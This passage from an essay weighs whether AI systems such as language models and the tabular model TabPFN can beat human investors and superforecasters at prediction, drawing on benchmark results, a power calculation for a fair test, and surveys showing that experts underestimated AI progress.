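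### Knowledge from outside the sample

AI can get around a shortage of past cases by using what it has learned elsewhere. Language models have general knowledge from text, and for some of them this was enough to pick successful founders from career records alone. Each new generation of models gets this knowledge without anyone training it for the task. Alexander reported in November 2026 that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. An early entry by xAI to ForecastBench shows how little extra engineering can be needed. According to Bastani and colleagues, the company gave its model the question and standard search tools, then averaged eight of its forecasts. In January the entry was tied for second place, behind the superforecasters.

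A newer method uses a model pretrained on tables instead of text. Prior Labs trains its neural network, TabPFN, on artificial tables. A program generates a set of causal relationships, creates a table from them and hides some of the outcomes, which the network learns to predict. After training on a vast number of these tables, it can use the rows with known outcomes in a real table it has never seen to predict the missing ones, without further training. In effect, it has learned what relationships in tables tend to look like, so it needs fewer real cases to find a plausible one.

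For the investor with forty past companies and ten predictors, ordinary fitting gave an out-of-sample R² of −0.08. Starting from the assumption that every weight is probably small raises the expected R² to about 0.09, provided the assumption is exactly as strong as it should be. With 500 cases, both methods reach about 0.18. Equal weights reached 0.16 with forty cases, but only because a person had supplied the direction of every predictor.

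TabPFN has improved quickly. *TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs team, 2026) reports that the first version handled 1,000 rows of clean numbers and that the version of May 2026 handles up to a million. TabPFN-3 ranked first on TabArena, a collection of real tables, against rivals tuned for hours. Four months later its successor was well ahead of it, with a rating of 1796 to 1611 on the 36 smallest TabArena tables, which have 500 to 10,000 training rows (*TabPFN-3.5*, 2026). The ratings work like those in chess, so a gap of 185 points means the new version would beat TabPFN-3 about three times in four.

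TabPFN-3 had mixed results on medical tables in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026). It scored 0.842 on a diabetes table, where the decision-tree method XGBoost scored 0.828, and it led by a similar margin on heart disease. Both leads were smaller than the variation between repeated tests. It lost by clearer margins on two large collections of intensive-care records, 0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792.

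These results don't yet extend to the investor's case. A table with 500 rows is small for a bank but more than ten times the size of the investor's, and because successes are rare, even less of the investor's data is useful. TabPFN can also use only the columns someone has filled in, so it misses whatever the career records leave out.

Systems that read documents can supply some of the missing information. When researchers predicted the returns of private companies, text was more useful than reported valuations. Forecasting systems also depend heavily on text. In a live test, AIA Forecaster's Brier score, a measure of error, was about 3.6 times as high without web search. Prior Labs now sells a version of TabPFN-3 that accepts text in tables alongside numbers. An algorithm like Ye's could therefore use company announcements, which would remove part of the analysts' advantage even if the algorithm's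 judgment did not improve. It would still lack access to private conversations.

### Obstacles to AI

When outcomes take a long time to appear, both people and AI learn slowly, so the delay preserves a human lead only where one already exists. Private information gives people a clearer advantage, but only until someone writes it down, and investors who want to use AI have a reason to do that.

Warren Hatch of the forecasting company Good Judgment expects people to keep a role in forecasting. According to Good Judgment, he told the *New York Times* that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". That describes an algorithm fitted to old cases fairly well, but it describes a system that reads current news less well. On ForecastBench's market questions, which often concern unfamiliar events, an AI system has now ranked above the superforecasters'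 median forecast. One superforecaster in a survey that Good Judgment describes made a more modest prediction, that the last bit of improvement would be very hard for AI because it requires restraint and reliability on odd questions. Metaculus scores have moved very little since spring, which is consistent with this prediction, but two tournaments are too few to tell.

Access to deals protects famous investors rather than human judgment, because a well-known partner can use a good algorithm too.

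An accurate forecast can lose value when other people adapt to it. Suppose the best estimate of a start-up's value is €10 million, and an investor with a good model buys in at a valuation of €6 million, for an expected gain of 67%. If rival funds adopt the same model and bid the valuation up to €9 million, the expected gain drops to 11%, although the forecast is just as accurate. Thin evidence suggests that start-up success has already become slightly harder to predict as investors have adopted such tools. Fund managers can also write their prospectuses to score well with software. Elections and wars don't adapt to AI forecasts, which may be one reason AI has caught up so quickly in forecasting tournaments.

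Competition limits how much both people and AI can earn from being right. An investor's private insight about battery factories, for example, loses value once enough other investors share it. This limit on earnings is not evidence of whether people or AI are right more often.

### How long a fair test would take

An investment firm could try to settle the matter itself by letting its partners choose half of its investments and a model choose the other half. The number of investments needed on each side is roughly

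n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference that does.

In the founder benchmark, the success rate is 5.6% for companies backed by leading venture firms and 3.2% for those backed by Y Combinator. This is a large gap in practice, since the better investor has 75% more big successes. The variances of the two rates sum to 0.084 and the squared difference between the rates is 0.000576, so the firm needs about 1,140 investments on each side to detect the gap. If each side makes 20 a year, that takes 57 years. The last companies need another eight years to succeed or fail, for a total of 65.

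A larger gap would show up much sooner. If a model could find founders who succeed 18.5% of the time, the corrected figure for GPT-5, 96 investments on each side would be enough to distinguish it from the leading firms. The firm would make those investments in under five years and know the result in about thirteen. It could therefore learn within a career that AI is far better than its partners, but a smaller advantage would take longer to detect.

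Ten firms that pooled their results would need about six years of investments to detect the smaller gap, plus the eight-year wait. They would have to agree on one model and one definition of success, and their partners would differ in skill. An early sign of success, such as the next round of funding, would shorten the wait, but it is noisier, so the firms would need more investments.

The model in any of these tests would be many generations old by the time the test ended. The result would still be useful if the model won, because its successors would probably be better, but a win for the partners would show only that they could beat a model nobody used any more.

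### When experts expected AI to pass people

In its regular survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public in February 2026 when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment, the median answer was 2028 among the superforecasters, 2030 among the specialists and 2033 among the public. In July the institute reported that several systems were already statistically tied with the superforecasters. Although a tie falls short of beating them, even the 2028 median now looks late.

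A straight-line extension of past AI scores gave a better forecast than the panel did. In January, Bastani and colleagues used this method to estimate that AI would match the superforecasters in June on data questions, in August on market questions and in November overall. AI caught up on data questions in May, and an AI system first ranked above the superforecasters on market questions in July. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute contrasted two guesses about how long AI would take to catch up. Tyler Cowen's one to two years was close, while Nate Silver's 10 to 15 years already looks far too long for this test.

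Forecasters made the same mistake about other kinds of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The table combines some of Todd's examples with one from the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

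| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |
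| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (specialists), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

Actual progress nearly overtook the software forecast while the survey was still open. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI specialists somewhat less. One cause was misreading exponential growth, a mistake Todd admits making. On an exponential curve, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks. The same mistake would lead an expert to dismiss a model that finds only a few good founders today.

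Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for several tests in 2025 were about right, except on a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. The superforecasters' weakness also seems specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament on risks that included climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It found that superforecasters and subject specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

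The spring survey also asked panellists when most of them would agree that AI had overtaken people across a much wider range of work. The standard was an AI system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the person. The median specialist gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen, they expected it by 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The median superforecaster chose 2047. Because the definition covers every such occupation, the date depends on the last one in which AI meets the standard.

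The panellists' record on shorter forecasts suggests that these dates are too late, but most of the panel could take much longer to agree that AI has passed human professionals than AI takes to do it. Panellists can see within weeks whether a system forecasts elections better than professionals do. They would have to wait about a decade to see whether it picks investments better than venture investors, or fund managers better than pension funds.
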